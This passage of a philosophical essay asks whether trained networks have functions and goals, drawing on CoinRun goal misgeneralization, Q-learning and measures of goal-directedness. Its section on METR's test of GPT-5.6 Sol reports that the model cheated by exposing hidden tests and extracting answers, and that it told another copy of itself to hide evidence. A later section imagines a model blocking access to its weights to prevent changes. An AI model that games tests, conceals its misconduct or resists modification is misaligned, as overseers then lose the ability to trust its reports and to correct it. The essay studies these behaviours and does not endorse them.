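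Small changes to the training make a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels, the network became much better at going for the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the network learned to find coins anywhere.

### What the character was after

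In every rewarded run of the original training, the character moved right and reached the coin. Moving right helped to earn the reward by leading to the coin, so it was not a mere by-product like the heart's thumping. A selected effects theorist can therefore say that the habit of running right is *for* reaching the coin, and that it fails when the character runs past one. The network isn't broken, so this failure is more like a hen sitting on a golf ball than a malfunction. But a theorist who prefers the nearest selected effect could say that the habit is only for moving right, and the training history does not rule this out.

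An analyst using Cummins's method can explain how the network crosses levels or how it collects coins. In the training levels, the two explanations are almost the same. When the coin is moved, the network keeps its capacity to cross levels but collects coins mostly by accident. Cummins's method still gives no basis for calling either capacity the network's real purpose.

Tests with disturbances give more evidence about an agent's goal. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to find out whether the character was heading for the wall itself. The character reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. This suggests that its goal was to move right, rather than to reach the coin or the wall. Moving right gives the character no state to settle in, so in an endless level its position would have no attractor.

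Looking inside the network gives another answer. The network has an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward remains and helps to train the actor. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible. In a typical run through the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the character passed through. So if a goal is a state that the system represents as valuable, the critic's goal is to be at the wall, but the actor doesn't stop there. The actor is the better guide to where the character is heading, because it chooses the moves.

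According to the organizational theory, the network has no goal of its own here, because it does not need coins to continue existing. If the character falls into lava, the level ends but the network is unchanged.

The training rewards had not settled whether the goal was to reach the end of the level or to get the coin, and Armstrong and colleagues proposed letting a person settle it with a single choice. Their program explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward and produced both goals as hypotheses about what the reward was for. A person could then choose between two pictures, one illustrating each hypothesis. After further training on the chosen hypothesis, the network got the coin in 71.70 per cent of test levels. A version that pursued the average of the two hypotheses, without a human choice, got it in 65.42 per cent. The company that ran the test also owns the method,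 so the results need independent confirmation.

### Whether training is a kind of selection

For Garson, activities can become functions by making one member of a population outlast others, provided that the members affect one another's chances. An infant's cries meet this description, and so do the moves that a learner might make. Suppose a character moves right with probability $p$ and left otherwise. A simple learning rule makes each move more likely in proportion to the reward that follows it, and makes the other move less likely. The expected change is

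$$\Delta p = \alpha\,p\,(1-p)\,(r_R - r_L)$$

where $r_R$ and $r_L$ are the average rewards for moving right and left, and $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning. If we replace the rewards with numbers of offspring, this becomes a standard equation for natural selection between two types. The probabilities must add up to 1, so one move can gain only if the other loses.

The case for selection is weaker for the network's *weights*, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. During training, a program calculates how to change each weight to improve the result, then changes it slightly. The weights influence one another's changes, but no weight has to outlast a competing one. Ashby's homeostat was closer to selection because it tried settings blindly and kept one that worked.

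*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) argues that training can create functions without a population. Following Shea, Butlin treats learning from feedback as a source of functions alongside natural selection. Training keeps combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifies those that don't, so the function of a combination is the effect that led the program to keep it. Butlin admits that the analogy with natural selection is imperfect, but points out that learning processes themselves come from evolution or design and so already have functions, which helps to distinguish them from rocks wearing one another down on a beach.

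Garson also reports Brandon Conley's view that only things that reproduce can acquire functions directly. Conley thinks a synapse can still have a *derived* function, because it comes from a mechanism whose function is to produce such things. The same reasoning could apply to CoinRun. Engineers built the training program to produce networks that collect coins, so collecting coins would be the network's function and running past them would be a failure. This answer is clear, but it makes the network's purpose extrinsic, like a torpedo's.

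The question also matters for theories of meaning. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) asks how the internal states of a language model, which learns from text alone, could be about anything in the world. Many philosophers think that a state can represent something only if it can misrepresent it, and that a history of selection or learning sets the standard for what counts as misrepresentation. For example, cells in the brain's visual system have the function of detecting edges, so they misrepresent the world when they respond as if to an edge and there is none. If training creates functions too, some states of a language model might misrepresent the world in the same sense.

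### How a later reward strengthens an earlier move

Butlin distinguishes having a function from having a goal. AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, sorts images into 1,000 categories. Its training program gives it an image, compares its answer with the correct label and adjusts the weights. AlexNet's answer has no effect on which image comes next, so it can't learn to do one thing in order to make another possible. Butlin concludes that AlexNet has functions but no goals.

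A system trained by reinforcement learning can learn to take steps that pay off only later. In a method called Q-learning, the system stores an estimate $Q$ of the total reward that will follow each action in each situation. After acting, it corrects the estimate by some fraction of

$$R + \gamma\,Q_{\text{next}} - Q_{\text{now}}$$

where $R$ is the reward it has just received, $Q_{\text{next}}$ is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and $\gamma$ is a number that makes later rewards count for less.

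Suppose opening one door leads only to a second door, and opening the second earns a reward of 10. Both estimates start at 0, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the system makes the full correction each time.

| Run | Correction for the first door | Correction for the second door | Estimates after the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 10 + 0 − 0 = 10 | 0 and 10 |
| 2 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 | 9 and 10 |

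The reward in the first run changes a stored estimate, and that estimate raises the value of opening the first door in the second run. Engineers describe this as passing credit back from the reward to earlier actions, but it involves no backward causation, because the reward has no effect on the first door opened in the first run.

Butlin counts a system as an agent if it learned to produce its outputs through a process sensitive to such later benefits. It remains an agent after its training stops. Another network trained only to copy its moves would not be an agent, even if it behaved identically. Butlin accepts this, and also that Swampman would not immediately be an agent. Both verdicts will be hard to accept for anyone who wants agency to depend on what a system can do now.

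Butlin's theory and the wall test also disagree about CoinRun. On his theory, a system's goals depend on the rewards its actions were selected for, and only coins earned a reward, so the character fails when it runs past a coin, even though it now moves right very reliably. Its history determines what its training was for, but the result of the wall test is a better guide to its next move.

When GPT-3 was a leading language model, Butlin argued that a model trained only to predict the next word is not an agent, because its outputs during training don't affect its later inputs. Developers now also train language models on longer tasks, in which the model runs a command that changes a file, reads the result and receives a reward that depends on the outcome. This training appears to meet his condition. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* goes further and suggests that reinforcement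 learners can act for reasons if they use a model of their surroundings to search ahead.

### Three scores for one model

A language-model agent can do a task in a way its testers forbid. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, found this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

METR was trying to measure the model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR estimates this by giving a model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) stresses that the length is the time a person would need, not how long the model runs.

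The following invented results, for 20 tasks of each length, show how scoring affects the horizon:

| Time a person needs | Solved within the rules | Passed by cheating | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 hours | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 16 hours | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The model's horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, is 4 hours if cheating counts as failure and 16 hours if it counts as success. It is about 7 hours if we leave the cheating attempts out and fit a curve to the rest.

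GPT-5.6 Sol's scores differed far more. METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

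METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

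Whether these attempts succeeded depends on the norm. They failed by the rules of the task, but the rewards used in training might supply a different norm. Suppose that OpenAI had trained the model on tasks where an automatic check rewarded passing tests, and that some exploits had gone unnoticed. Training would then have selected exploiting tests, just as it selected running right in CoinRun. A selected effects theorist would have to say that this behavior was performing its function, even though METR scores it as failure.

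A norm of the model's own would have to come from some other source. On the organizational theory, that source would be what the system needs to continue existing, but neither solving a task nor cheating on it repairs the model or keeps it running.

METR also says the model concealed some of its misbehaviour. In incidents that OpenAI reported to METR, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence. This suggests that information about what overseers would object to influences its behaviour. But someone who hides a theft may know the law without accepting it, so concealment doesn't make the testers' rules the model's own standard. METR thinks the wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats.

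### Measuring goal-directedness

Langosco and colleagues used a formal measure based on work by Laurent Orseau and colleagues in 2018. It compares two ways of predicting a system's path. One treats the system as an agent heading for some goal, and the other treats it as a *device* that follows fixed rules for responding to what it senses. The probability of a path $\tau$ under each description is

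$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $R$ is a possible goal, $d$ is a possible set of rules, and $\eta$ is the probability we assign to each before observing the path. A system counts as goal-directed if the first description predicts its path better.

Suppose a maze has 400 squares, and for any goal there is only one best move from each square. A walker takes the shortest route to a square 20 steps away. If every square is equally likely to be the goal, and an agent always makes the best move, the path has a probability of at least 1 in 400 under the agent description. A device with a separate, randomly chosen rule for each square has a 1 in 4 chance of making each of the 20 moves, so its probability of taking the path is $(1/4)^{20}$, or about $9 \times 10^{-13}$. The path is nearly three billion times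 more probable under the agent description because a single goal accounts for all 20 moves.

Langosco and colleagues calculated the measure for four kinds of path on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. In their results, a lower number means a better prediction:

| Path | Agent description | Device description | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
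| goes to the old place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| wanders unless it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

On this measure, a walker that goes to the wrong place is as clearly an agent as one that goes to the right place, while a walker that has lost its skill is probably a device. But Langosco and colleagues made these paths by hand to illustrate the distinction, and did not apply the measure to CoinRun. The CoinRun character might count as a device if the permitted rules included "keep moving right", since a program that did only that got the coin almost as often.

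Other measures apply to one goal at a time. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe one by MacDermott and colleagues. It measures how well we can predict a system's choices by assuming that the system is trying to achieve a given goal. For a mouse in a maze with cheese, the score is lowest if the mouse moves at random and highest if it always makes the uniquely best move towards the cheese.

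A poor performance can also come from a lack of ability. Everitt and colleagues therefore first estimate a system's abilities in controlled settings, then calculate how well it could do at a task if it used them fully. Suppose one language model could complete 80 of 100 tasks but completes 60, while a weaker one could complete 50 and does. The weaker model makes fuller use of its abilities, so it is more goal-directed in this sense. But the tester supplies the goal, so the comparison doesn't show whether either model has a goal of its own.

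### Whether any measure can be objective

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think such a measure describes only how well a formal model fits a system, and they support this with several variations on an example involving a mouse and cheese.

If the maze contains no cheese, or if every move leads into the same black hole, the best possible behaviour looks the same as random wandering. MacDermott and colleagues partly answer this by proving that a system cannot be goal-directed towards an outcome it can't affect. But it can be unclear what counts as affecting an outcome.

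Goals can also be more or less specific. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only something to stop its hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard raise the same problem for researchers who look for goals inside a network. Xu and Rivera, for example, train a classifier to recognize goal-directedness from a network's internal activity, but their method still needs a way to distinguish a goal from a slightly more specific one.

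With two mice, the calculation becomes difficult because each mouse's best move may depend on the other's, and the other may be bluffing. The computation needed to solve such problems grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

The last argument shows only that a measure may be impractical, since a quantity can be objective even if nobody can calculate it. CoinRun illustrates the more serious problem of finer goals. Moving the coin ruled out one goal and the permeable wall ruled out another, but moving right still has finer versions that neither test can separate. Even so, as with Cummins's method, people's choice of what to compare does not determine the result. Langosco and colleagues chose to test whether the character would stop at the wall, but their interests did not affect whether it stopped. This supports the claim that each comparison has an objective answer, but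 not the claim that a system has one true goal that a good enough measure would find.

### Whose purposes they are

Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros argued in 2024 that large language models are not autonomous agents. They applied three conditions from an earlier theory of agency: an agent must be an individual produced by its own activity, be a source of its interaction with its surroundings, and generate its own norms. In their view, a language model fails the first and third conditions and at least partly fails the second. It can do purposeful work, but the purpose comes from people.

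López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, similarly hold that the purposes of ordinary artifacts such as thermostats come from a user or designer. They also reject the idea that returning to a preferred state is enough for agency. In their theory, autonomy requires a system to regenerate the constraints that make it what it is, while those constraints decay at different rates. Agency also requires the system to anticipate what may happen and adjust how it interacts with its surroundings accordingly. They do not think the source of a system's purpose can by itself separate every organism from every possible machine.

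A language model's weights fail the test of regeneration. They remain on a disk without the model doing anything to maintain them, and the model can go unused for a year and then run as before. A running model does depend on constant electricity, as a flame depends on wax and air, but people and other machines supply that electricity.

The answer changes if we consider a larger system. A company may use the income from a model to pay for the computers and staff that keep the model running. The model then helps maintain the company that maintains it, alongside other parts that do different jobs. If the organizational theory applies to social organizations, as Mossio and Saborido allow, the model has a function in the company. But it has that function as a part, like a heart in an animal, so it still doesn't have purposes of its own.

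### What an agent would have to keep going

Suppose a company gives an agent 100 dollars and leaves it to rent its own server. The server costs 40 dollars a day, and the agent earns 30 by selling its work. If nothing changes, the money will run out after ten days and the server will shut down. To keep the server running, the agent must increase its daily earnings by more than 0.50 dollars each day, by the same calculation used for the bacterium's store of energy: $10^2/(2 \times 100) = 0.5$. This requirement follows from the agent's own situation, and the agent could fail to meet it even while passing every test its makers had set.

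That would be a large step towards a norm of its own, but organizational theorists could reasonably ask for more. Paying rent keeps the agent running, as finding food keeps an animal alive, but the animal also rebuilds the organs that digest the food. The agent would have to maintain at least some of what it runs on, for instance by repairing damaged weights, replacing broken software and finding new servers when old ones fail. These activities would also have to depend on one another. The agent would still rely on power stations and chip factories, but animals also rely on plants and sunlight they do not make.

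Resisting shutdown would not be enough. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a language model that blocks access to its own weights to prevent changes. Such a model might last longer, but like Boorse's gas leak, it would only be stopping people from interfering. It would not be producing or repairing anything it needs.

The makers could also train an agent to do all this upkeep. Its goals would then have an extrinsic origin, but so does an animal's heart, if natural selection counts as outside the animal. On the organizational theory, the agent qualifies if its upkeep now sustains the system that carries it out. An agent that only maintained a simulated battery would not qualify, because its network would survive unchanged when the battery reached zero.

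### Functions and moral interests

The philosopher John Basl has asked whether a machine's functions could give it interests that we ought to take into account. In a 2014 paper he distinguished psychological interests, which require a mind, from "teleo interests", which depend only on the ends a thing is organized to serve. Drought seems bad for a tree even if the tree feels nothing, perhaps because it interferes with what the tree's parts are for.

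Basl and Ronald Sandler had argued the year before that this reasoning is hard to limit to living things. If a history of natural selection gives a tree a good of its own, a history of design seems to give an artifact one too. The case for a trained network looks at least as strong, because training resembles selection more closely than ordinary design does. Moving the coin in CoinRun would then be bad for the network. Basl concluded that even if the machines of the time had teleo interests, people did not need to consider those interests. He later used the comparison with artifacts to argue against giving moral standing to organisms that feel nothing.

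An organizational theorist could try to exclude the CoinRun agent by saying that only things that maintain themselves can have a good. But then a candle flame would count again, and the agent that rents its own server might count too. Holt's objection to McLaughlin applies to that agent. Its earnings help keep it running, but this does not show that running is good for it. If it had experiences, it might have psychological interests as well, but we cannot determine from any of the theories of function whether it has experiences.
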